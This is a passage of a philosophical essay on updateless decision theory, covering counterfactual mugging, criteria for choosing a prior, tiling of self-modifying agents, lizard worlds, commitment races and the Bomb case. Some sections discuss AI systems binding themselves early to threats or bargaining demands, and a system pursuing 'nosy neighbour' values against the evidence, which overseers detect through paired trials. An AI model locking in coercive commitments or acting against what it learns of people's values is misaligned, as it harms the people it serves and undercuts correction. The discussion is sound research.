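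Dai considers letting people freeze their current selfish values, but doesn't claim to know whether they should. The soul would then want the welfare of one fully described adult, including her memories and bank balance. If non-existence counts as zero, it would pay Prometheus whenever *V* is greater than *c*. But it would have to know exactly who she is without knowing whether she will exist. A soul with an equally full description of the person on the next blueprint would pay for that person instead. The adult prefers the first soul because she cares about herself, but she began to do so only after Prometheus had finished with her blueprint.

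## Testing a proposed position against what it should satisfy

An agent who consults whichever soul happens to favour her has no reason to trust its answer, so she needs conditions that a proposed position can fail. Carlsmith asks how to pick out a position that nobody ever held, and which desiderata are even relevant. Nobody seems to have published a list, but one can assemble six tests from conditions that several people have proposed in passing.

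| Test | A position passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | it has consistent beliefs and values about everything the payoffs depend on | a belief or value that affects the payoffs is missing or contradicts another |
| Return | putting back the forgotten evidence restores the agent's present beliefs, or she can explain the difference | a difference remains that she can't explain |
| Line | a rule chosen in advance settles what to forget and what to keep | someone decides item by item, with an eye on the verdict |
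| Endorsement | the agent, knowing all she knows, accepts a reason to judge from it | she has no reason, or only likes the verdict |
| Stability | she will not later want to judge from a different position | she expects to want one |
| Computability | she can work out what it prescribes for the situation she is in | nobody can work this out |

### Coherence against a fair opponent

The coherence test is a synthesis that applies the standard argument that inconsistent beliefs lead to sure losses only to beliefs that affect the choice. In the mugging, these are beliefs about the digit, Omega's skill and honesty, and rivals such as No-mega. In the Prometheus case, the position also needs a value for never existing.

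The nine-year-old fails because she gave the game a probability of 0.002 but gave 0.0015 each to "game and even" and "game and odd". By those numbers, she should pay $1.50 for a ticket worth $1,000 if the game happens and the digit is even, and $1.50 for one worth $1,000 if the game happens and the digit is odd. She should also sell for $2 a ticket that pays $1,000 if the game happens. Together, the three trades lose her $1 whatever happens.

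Demski and colleagues point out that the betting argument tacitly assumes that the bettor knows as much as the agent. In mathematics, inferences vary in difficulty and don't divide neatly into known and unknown, so a fair test must also limit the bettor's computing time, much as the definition of a logical inductor does. The child still fails, because the bettor only has to add two numbers. A position that allows a minute of thought can pass while assigning probability one-half to "the trillionth decimal is even".

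### Putting the evidence back

The return test comes from Meacham's rule for ur-priors. If we remove the digit and its traces, then condition the resulting position on them, we should get back what she believes today.

She has to name the evidence beforehand, or almost any position will pass. Let P be a position that gives positive probability to each of finitely many worlds, and let Q be her present beliefs. Invent a signal that occurs in world *w* with probability

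*k* · Q(*w*) / P(*w*),

where *k* is small enough that this never exceeds 1. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from P and receives the signal ends up at exactly Q. Huttegger traces this way of representing a change of belief, called superconditioning, to work by Diaconis and Zabell. With its help, even a position that took Omega for an almost certain fraud could lead back to an agent who trusts Omega, by way of a signal that nobody ever received. Only a position that rules out something she now thinks possible would fail. A child who was completely certain of her religion is in that situation, since no evidence leads from her beliefs to the adult's doubts.

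The test allows differences that the agent can explain, because present evidence is sometimes worse than past evidence. Suppose that at twenty she read a careful survey and concluded that 95 per cent of predictors keep their word. She has since forgotten the survey, and what she remembers supports only 70 per cent. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs their earlier evidence supported, even if their later evidence no longer does. He argues that dropping them would foreseeably make people less accurate, expose them to simple sure losses, and let them raise their confidence in whatever they wished were true by manipulating their evidence. If he is right, she should stay at 95 per cent, and a position that leads back to 70 has not failed, because she can explain the gap by the better evidence she once had. An agent has no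 such explanation if she changes her mind about the odds on a digit because Omega has just sent her a bill.

If Easwaran and Stern are right about coherence over time, failing this test doesn't necessarily make an agent irrational. But it does mean she can't defend the position as her own beliefs with some evidence removed.

### A rule for what to forget

Demski and colleagues offer a possible line, close to the rule in *Doubts about Updatelessness* that an agent should learn whatever the predictor keeps fixed. In their version of the mugging, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives $100 to agents it predicts would have paid on heads. The coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

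Suppose she sees ten heads in a row. The probability of another head is then 11/12, and paying is worth (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, an expected loss of about 83 cents. If Omega considers only what she would do after those ten heads, she should take them into account and refuse. If Omega averages over what she might have done after each possible run of practice tosses, she should ignore the ten heads and pay. In both cases, she updates on exactly the information that Omega updates on when it imagines the other outcome.

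This rule is principled in the sense that she can apply it without first checking which answer it gives. (That requirement is a further piece of synthesis.) Demski and colleagues would like to treat uncertainty about mathematics the same way, but they say it is not yet clear how, partly because it is not obvious what counts as an observation when someone is only thinking.

### Endorsing a position that costs money

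*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* observes that UDT has free parameters that nobody knows how to set. It suggests grounding them by asking why, and how far, we would endorse the resulting behaviour from our current perspective. But if endorsing a position meant expecting to gain today by following it, every position that favoured paying Omega would fail this test.

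So the agent has to endorse two other things: the standards that set the position's probabilities and a reason for using those probabilities in place of her own. Macé and colleagues provide for the standards, since their open-minded agent adopts the prior that she now thinks she should have had, but this doesn't give her a reason to use it in place of her current probabilities. The lullaby child may agree that one-half is the right probability of "even" for someone who never heard the lullaby and still see no point in paying. The position then fails the test for her, though it could satisfy the test for an agent with the same beliefs who cares about a world where Omega bet on the opposite parity.

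### What *Understanding Trust* proves about stability

Demski and colleagues study which properties "tile", meaning that they persist in agents that can modify themselves, because designers of AI systems want safeguards to last. Causal decision theory does not tile, since an agent who follows it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather turn herself into someone who takes only one box.

In the formal model, some of the available acts are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond to some observation in a particular way. Each has a twin that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The effective version of a policy replaces every self-modification with its twin and directly prescribes the responses that the modification would have forced.

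The main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. An agent who chooses the best complete policy, as in UDT1.1, therefore never strictly prefers one that involves self-modification. Any such policy has the same expected utility as its effective version, which she could choose without modifying herself. The assumption fails if somebody rewards actual self-modification but not a perfect imitation of it.

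Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything and no earlier self has to trust a later one. They would prefer a result for UDT1.0, which chooses a response to one observation at a time. But an agent following UDT1.0 can choose badly because of how she expects to respond to other observations. Suppose someone asks her twice to press a red or a green button, and erases her memory of the first press before the second. She always knows which try she is on, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If she thinks it 80 per cent likely that she presses red on the other try, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so she presses red. She would have done better to rewire herself to follow UDT1.1.

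Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT1.0 agent has no incentive to modify itself if such traps never arise, but they concede that this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. In a more elaborate theorem, the agent reasons about its decision procedure without knowing which acts it will choose. The theorem requires, among other things, that each self-modification change only one response and never trigger another, and that the agent know it follows UDT1.0. The agent must also value "whatever turns out to be the best act" at least as highly as it would value that act if it could name it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their results mathematical sketches.

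These proofs restrict the prior only through their assumptions. An agent whose position assigns "even" a probability of one in a million is no more inclined to rewire herself than one whose position assigns it one-half, because each judges the rewiring from her own position. An agent who wanted to please the square circle would be just as stable. So tiling can support a decision rule, but it can't help anyone choose between priors.

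The stability test in the table therefore goes further. It is a synthesis that also covers agents whose prior can change as they think of new possibilities. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to close her mind and commit to a known policy from then on only if at least one of three things is true: staying open-minded takes more computation, she expects it to lead her to beliefs or preferences that she now rejects, or others treat open-minded agents differently. For example, a fixed policy may be easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Such treatment would also violate Policy Fairness, because her results would depend on more than her behaviour.

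### Working out the answer

An agent with 300 possible observations and two possible responses to each has 2³⁰⁰ policies to compare, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Demski and colleagues conclude that no powerful agent could choose its whole policy in one calculation, and that such an agent must do some new calculation when it meets a situation. So the computability test, which responds to Carlsmith's worry that nobody could know what policy an idealised position implies, requires an answer only for the situation at hand. The mugging passes this test easily if the probabilities are given.

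When an agent is uncertain about mathematics, what she "observes" as she thinks is the whole state of her beliefs, so her policy has to cover whole belief states. This is a problem for a logical inductor, which on any given day has probabilities for only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of them, so the inductor has no probability for the belief states that the policy has to cover. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these oversized sentences in unpublished work. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules and a few more conditions would make a version of UDT workable, but they have not shown it.

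### Verdicts that hold across many positions

None of the tests requires a position to be fully determinate, because a verdict can survive a good deal of vagueness. If Omega asks for $1,000 and offers a reward of *R*, paying is better when the probability of "even" is above

1,000 / (*R* + 1,000).

For a reward of $1,000,000 this is 1/1001. Suppose we can say only that "even" has a probability between 1 and 99 per cent, and that Omega is at least 50 per cent likely to keep its word. In the worst case, the expected gain from paying is still 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $4,010. Paying is better from every position in the range, so nobody needs to choose between them.

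With a reward of only $1,500, the threshold rises to 0.4. If Omega is certain to keep its word, the policy of paying is worth $250 from a position that gives "even" a probability of one-half, and minus $250 from one that gives it 0.3. The nine-year-old's mistake in adding now matters too. The possible repairs put "even" at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three favour paying when the reward is a million dollars, but at $1,500 the lowest favours refusing.

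When positions that pass equally well disagree like this, no single policy is best from "the" position. The agent should probably keep her money, because she knows that paying costs her $1,000, and the case for ignoring that knowledge depended on the position favouring payment.

### Six candidates

The next table scores six positions for an agent who learned the fifth decimal of pi at age ten and committed herself to updatelessness at age thirty. It treats the digit as something one has to look up, because otherwise every fully consistent position would give "even" a probability of 0.

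| Position | Coherence | Return | Line | Endorsement | Stability | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood self | After repairs | No | A birthday | No | No | Yes |
| Idealised childhood self | Yes | Possibly | No | Possibly | Unclear | No |
| Self at the moment of committing | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Revised prior of an open-minded agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | In small games |
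| Ur-prior | If her standards are settled | Yes | No | Partly | No | Sometimes |
| Featureless soul | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

An adult can easily consult her childhood self about a simple game, but she has no reason to defer to the child's religion or arithmetic. Making the child far more intelligent removes those faults but gives no rule for what the child should know. A child intelligent enough to be worth consulting would also work out the fifth decimal at once unless we forbade it, and the adult can't calculate what a mind so much better than her own would decide.

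The self at the moment of committing meets the criteria best, as expected, because the agent really was that person and had a reason to choose that date. However, this position may not be stable. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* notes that EDT does not tile, so an agent who starts from it might modify herself in increasingly arcane ways until nobody could understand her policy. An agent who judges policies from this position would also refuse Omega, because at thirty she already knew the fifth decimal.

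Macé and colleagues' revised prior clearly separates what the agent keeps from what she forgets. She keeps everything she can now conceive of and forgets the evidence she has gained since she became updateless. The prior is constructed so that she endorses its probabilities, but these may change whenever she conceives of a new possibility. Macé and colleagues also set aside uncertainty about logic, so their proposal gives no guidance on digits. An ur-prior passes the return test because Meacham defines the rule that way. But it leaves out all evidence, so the agent needs another rule for deciding which evidence to put back, and her standards may have changed by next year.

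The soul meets the requirements that a position can meet without having any content. The line between what it remembers and what it forgets is simple because it forgets everything, including Omega's offer, and stable because nothing ever happens to the soul. *Existing UDTs*, whose author spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists, reports no agreement among them on how far back to go. For positions from before the agent's creation, the paper identifies no class of priors that is clearly safe, short of near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

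So none of the six positions passes every test. If the coin landed only a minute ago, the agent has a better position available, which consists of her beliefs from just before the toss plus the terms of the deal. It passes five of the tests fairly easily, as long as Omega's imagined case doesn't change her other beliefs. Whether it passes the endorsement test depends on whether she has accepted a reason to pay.

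Some of the failures occur because improving a position by one test can make it worse by another. A position needs computing time to become coherent, but with enough time the computation will also produce the digit. A line that follows the predictor changes from one game to the next, so the agent has no single position to keep stable. The sharpest conflict is between endorsement and stability. The agent's endorsements change as she learns, so she must either revise the position or be governed by one she no longer endorses.

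### Resolving now, deciding later

Wei Dai has described a resolution that might ease this last conflict. A person who suspects that updatelessness is right, but isn't sure, doesn't have to adopt it today. She can resolve that if she ever solves the philosophical problems and decides in its favour, she will become updateless using today's prior rather than her beliefs at that time. Dai saw nothing to stop anyone from carrying this out. In Dai's view, the conscious part of a mind has no definite decision algorithm and runs on ideas, so it can adopt this one.

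The resolution preserves today's prior while she thinks, so she can still use it after learning more. Suppose that Omega tosses its coin next year, it lands tails, and Omega asks for $100 only after she has made up her mind about updatelessness. She would know about the toss by then, so she would refuse if she went by her beliefs on that day, but she pays if she goes by today's prior. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will decide for updatelessness, however the coin lands, and Omega foresees her decision, the resolution is worth 0.4 × $4,950, or $1,980. An outright commitment to pay would be worth $4,950, so keeping the philosophical question open costs her $2,970 in this game.

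On the six tests, today's prior does about as well as the self at the moment of committing, and it is equally useless for the fifth decimal. She also has to endorse it twice, today and again on the day she decides. On that day she might prefer to go back to her beliefs at fifteen, as Dai imagined DiGiovanni doing, and the resolution doesn't rule this out.

DiGiovanni doubted that the plan works for every purpose. The agent may hope to keep cooperating with the many people who are in a similar state of mind today. But by the time she decides, they will all have learned different things, so her choice may no longer be much evidence about theirs. This problem doesn't arise with Omega, which predicts her individually.

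She would also need a record, because in twenty years she will remember today's probabilities about as well as she now remembers the ones she had at nine. She can write down one-half for the trillionth decimal of pi, but not a probability for a being she hasn't thought of yet. To cover such beings, she would need something like the revised prior of Macé and colleagues, which changes whenever she thinks of something new.

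## What a badly chosen position costs

An agent who commits to today's prior and acts on it for the next twenty years will keep acting on its mistakes, because she never lets later evidence correct them.

### Lizard worlds

Abram Demski illustrates this with Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to decide as an updateful agent would. Suppose the agent's prior gave her an even chance of being born there or on Earth. On Earth she will meet Omega and its coin, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more than a policy of refusing. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that to her, refusing has the higher expected value under her prior. She therefore refuses to pay Omega, although she has lived on Earth all her life and knows she will never meet a lizard who could reward her.

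The probability can be far smaller if the reward is large. Suppose her prior gives one chance in a million to a world whose ruler pays 1,000,000,000 units of utility to anyone who would burn 100 units on seeing our world. She sees our world. A policy of burning is worth

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 − 0.999999 × 100,

or about 1,000 − 100 = 900, so she burns the 100 units. An updateful agent with the same prior notices which world she is in, gives the ruler's world a probability of 0, and keeps them.

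One of Demski's readers asked whether this problem is specific to UDT, since any Bayesian might start out fairly confident that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so avoid apples all her life. Demski answered that UDT has this problem in addition to the one with the lizards. The apple god is supposed to rule the agent's own world, so an updateful agent who learns more about that world may come to doubt that he exists. Learning more doesn't help an updateless agent with the lizards in the same way, because she already knows she isn't in their world and her policy stays the same.

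A simplicity rule offers some protection, because a world that rewards conduct on Earth needs a description long enough to pick out Earth. The ruler could get around this by rewarding conduct in many worlds. But if utility has an upper limit, he has to divide his reward among them. If he spreads it evenly over a million worlds, ours gets 1,000 units. At one chance in a million, that is worth a thousandth of a unit, so the agent keeps her 100. Demski makes this point about bounded utility but also sees a way around it. The ruler can give the whole reward only to agents who would burn 100 units in every one of the million worlds. A single refusal then forfeits everything, so burning is again worth about 900 units.

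Another reader suggested that limits on computing power would solve the problem of the lizards. An agent with little time to think should spend it on more likely worlds, and lizards with equally little time have no reason to think about us. That may well be true of people, but it doesn't help someone who wants to specify an ideal position and then work out which policy is best from there.

The agent can't dismiss the lizards on principle either, because the argument for burning the 100 units has the same form as the argument for paying Omega. In both cases she gives something up because a predictor would have rewarded her in a world that she knows isn't hers. If she ignores every world that her evidence has ruled out, she also ignores the one where the coin landed heads. The cases differ only in how much weight the prior gives those worlds. For any sacrifice that a position recommends, it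 helps to ask which worlds supply the reward and how firmly anyone can defend their probabilities. Omega's reward comes from worlds that hold half the prior probability, and the fair coin justifies that figure. The ruler's reward justifies the sacrifice only if its probability is above about one in ten million, and nobody has a method for telling whether an imaginary ruler's probability is one in a million or one in a hundred million.

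Values can go wrong in the same way. In an example from Demski's discussion with his readers, the designers of an AI system don't know whether people ultimately value puppies or rainbows. They give each hypothesis a probability of one-half and expect the system to find out which is true. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, since puppies are harder to make. The wrong choice is worth nothing. The result depends on whether each hypothesis assigns value only to what the system makes in its own world, or also to what it makes in the other one.

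| Policy | Values cover one world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, the system makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies. Demski calls the hypotheses that lead to this "nosy neighbours". When a reader doubted that they made sense, Demski replied that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning. Overseers could at least detect the fault by giving the system opposite evidence in two trials and checking whether it plans to make rainbows in both.

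### Racing to commit

Even a prior without lizards can belong to someone who hasn't thought for long enough. When Daniel Kokotajlo first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit himself. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), he explains why agents with more control over themselves might commit too early.

Kokotajlo's essay is about agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever threats are likely to work and give in to credible threats. When two of them meet, the one who commits first usually gets her way, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws her steering wheel out of the window. "First" here refers to the order in which they learn about each other, not the order in time. An agent who keeps thinking may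 work out what the other has committed to, and will then give in to it. So each has a motive to commit before thinking much, and becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once.

The worst outcomes occur when both parties commit in ignorance. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution as a bully. That solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

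These solutions can clash. Suppose the two systems are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first $66.67 and the second $33.33, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could have hoped for. If the first holds out for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the second for its Nash share, they need $116.67 between them. Each regards the other as a bully, though both wanted only what they considered fair. They may not discover the mistake until they meet, many years after committing.

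Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not protect agents from this, because they would have to see the problem coming before they committed, and the race pushes them to commit while they still know little. He does not claim to be certain that the problem is a big one.

### What learning costs and what it buys

Martín Soto described the difficulty more generally in 2024. An agent who lets her choice depend on a fact can respond well to that fact, but anyone who predicts her can then use the dependence against her. For example, if she will accept whatever share of a resource her partner leaves, a partner who knows this will leave her very little. If she ignores what her partner does, she can't be exploited in this way, but she may end up in a conflict she could have avoided.

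Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If her decision depends on the facts, a predictor can exploit that too. If it doesn't, she has in effect made the decision from her prior. So she has to decide in advance which facts to use, based on her beliefs at the time.

Sometimes the sorting is easy. Suppose the agent knew that the trillionth decimal digit of pi would be useful to her only on a television quiz. She could plan to work it out if the host asked, answer, and forget it at once, so she would still be ignorant of it when Omega came. But she usually can't foresee what a fact will be useful for or who will try to exploit her knowledge of it.

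Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents who are afraid to learn. An updateless agent responds to news in the way, and to the extent, that her past self would have wanted. A simple argument supports him. She can ignore any information she receives, so every policy that was open to her without it is still open to her with it. By her own prior, then, she never has a reason to stay ignorant, unless somebody punishes her just for knowing.

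Soto agreed and admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents in places, but he replied that the problem is in choosing the policy. An agent uses her prior to bet on whether an act should depend on a given fact, and agents with different priors will bet differently and may fail to coordinate. This seems right, because Yudkowsky's point guarantees only that information won't hurt her as judged by her prior, which is of little use if her prior is wrong.

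Another reader objected that updateless agents can't race, because an agent who calculates her decision is only discovering what it was always going to be. But as Soto pointed out, neither agent knows the result beforehand. One of them may stop thinking once she believes that if she is aggressive, the other will probably yield.

Demski hopes to get some of the benefits of both learning and commitment by accepting offers like Omega's only part of the time. Soto replies that on any one occasion the agent still has to give up one or the other.

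Under one proposal, the agent ignores her observations when she chooses a policy but always takes into account the results of her own calculations, which would remove her motive to stop thinking. She then pays Omega when it bets on a coin toss but refuses when it bets on a digit of pi, a loss that the reader who suggested this was willing to accept. The proposal should also make a position easier to specify, because nobody would need to construct a state of mind in which someone knows arithmetic but not the fifth decimal of pi. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculating and observing. He also worries that agents who don't follow the rule could take advantage of those who do.

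### Commitments by early AI systems

Much of this literature is about AI systems, since software may be able to bind itself far more firmly than a person can. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to the threat. Macé and colleagues developed open-minded updatelessness partly because they feared that commitment races would lead early systems to fix a policy before they had conceived of things such as the ideas about fairness that their bargaining partners might hold.

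The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AI systems, has since made this part of its research programme. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. The agenda promotes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever the original strategies were. For example, two systems might agree to simulate any fight between them and abide by the result. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, could lock in commitments that rule out such agreements.

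A mandatory delay might also help. Under one proposed protocol, commitments don't become binding until a fixed period has passed, when each party confirms or withdraws its own based on what the others have done. The two systems would see that their demands add up to 120 per cent while they could still change them, but they might then race to confirm first.

People disagree about how likely any of this is. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent system could resist the pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal would keep a small overlap between two commitments from ending in disaster. Soto thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent systems could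 easily coordinate without such races. Researchers have only begun to gather evidence from actual systems. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers have posted a brief report on their initial work evaluating models' willingness to make commitments.

One of Soto's readers proposed that an agent facing a bully should refuse just often enough to make bullying a bad strategy. If she turns down a demand for 60 per cent a little more than one time in six, the bully expects less than the 50 per cent it could have had by asking for half. But whenever she refuses, she gives up a certain 40 per cent and gets a fight. Soto asks why she would still want to refuse once she knows that the other side has committed itself, and what she would do about an opponent who punishes her standard of fairness.

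### Losing the safeguard

By refusing, she violates Guaranteed Payoffs, as she would by burning 100 units for the ruler of another world. The principle rules out both choices because it applies to what she knows now, however bad her prior is. An updateless agent can't use this principle. MacAskill designed the Bomb case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* to show how extreme the results can be. Functional decision theory requires the agent to save $100 by taking the left-hand box, even though she can see the bomb in it and will burn to death. He also makes her the last person in the universe, who will never meet another predictor, so she can't benefit from a reputation for choosing this way.

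Elias Schmied's July 2026 retelling replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up, and follows the thoughts of an agent who bound herself to updatelessness long ago. She weeps, curses Omega for its one mistake in a trillion trillion, reaches for the glitter, finds she can't betray her past self, and takes the box with the bomb. Schmied wants to make her choice understandable but admits it remains counterintuitive. The scene makes her loyalty believable, but it would be about as believable if her past self had been foolish.

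Defenders of the choice answer that the loss is tiny when judged in advance. If eight billion people each played this game once a second, about one would burn every four million years, and all the others would save $100 every time. People accept much greater risks for a much smaller benefit when they cross a road to buy a coffee.

This defence depends on the figure of one in a trillion trillion. Suppose that, from the chosen position, there is also some probability, *d*, that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in every left-hand box, and that avoiding death by the bomb is worth $10 million to the agent. A policy of taking the left box then costs about *d* × $10,000,000, and taking the right box costs $100. Left is better only if *d* is below 1 in 100,000. Few people would be that sure of a dead stranger's honesty, so from most realistic positions an updateless agent takes the right-hand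 box. Schmied says in a footnote that anyone who met such a situation in real life should rethink all her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone mad.

The puzzle stipulates that the predictor isn't a fraud, but someone who specifies a position can't stipulate that. An agent who sees the bomb has seen something to which her position assigned almost no probability, which is very strong evidence that the position is wrong about the predictor. She can act on that evidence only if the position already allowed for the possibility. If it ruled out fraud entirely, she will follow its policy and die, however obvious the fraud has become.

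The verdict also depends on what the predictor predicted. MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, but he doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. The predictor then foresees "left" and puts no bomb in the box, and in the rare case that it errs, the agent pays $100 and lives. Schmied closes this loophole by having Omega predict what she would do on seeing the bomb. With that wording, if her policy is to avoid visible bombs, there is nearly always a bomb, and she has to clean up the glitter.

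Even then, critics can object without disputing the arithmetic. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory*, finds the theory's recommendations "extremely implausible on their face", which is understandable in this case because the agent knows that she is the one in a trillion trillion.

### Accepting only held positions

A cautious agent might decide to judge policies only from positions she has actually held. This would still be better than following Guaranteed Payoffs without exception. Suppose a good predictor offers her a bet on a fair coin. She gets $2 if she wins and owes $1 if she loses, but the predictor pays her for a win only if it predicts that she would have paid after a loss. Someone who always follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after a loss, so she doesn't get paid for a win either, and the bet is worth nothing to her. An agent who keeps to the plan she made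 before the toss gains 50 cents on average.

The cautious agent loses out in problems that began before she existed. Suppose Omega tosses a separate coin for each of a thousand agents, and their designer creates them only afterwards. About 500 coins land tails. If the agents judge only from positions they have held, none of them pays and none receives anything. If they are willing to judge from before the toss, the 500 or so whose coins landed tails pay $100 each and the others receive $10,000 each, for a total gain of about $4,950,000. Caution saves $100 for each agent whose coin landed tails, so she has no reason to object to it, but the designer can see the loss across all the agents.

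The result is different if Omega bets on the fifth decimal of pi with all thousand agents at once. Each agent who pays loses $1,000, or $1,000,000 in total if all of them pay, and nobody receives a reward because the digit is odd for everyone. Unless other predictors take the opposite side, the cautious agents miss no reward that any of them could have received.

How much an agent loses by being cautious depends on how often such problems occur. Schmied thinks people lose very little, because hardly anyone was already predicting them in enough detail before they first thought of committing themselves. An AI system that is threatened as soon as it is switched on has more to lose. Soto doesn't expect counterfactual muggings themselves to be common, but he thinks bargaining between several agents may often have the same structure.

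Some of these losses can be avoided without any reference position. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes Stormy, who is thinking of blackmailing Donald. If Donald is so proud that he would rather see them both ruined than pay her, he most wants to refuse, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him. A designer could give an agent that pride from the start, regardless of its earlier beliefs, if it had any. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about other people than an FDT agent. He accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. To get Omega's $10,000 as well, the agent would have to want to pay debts on bets it never made.
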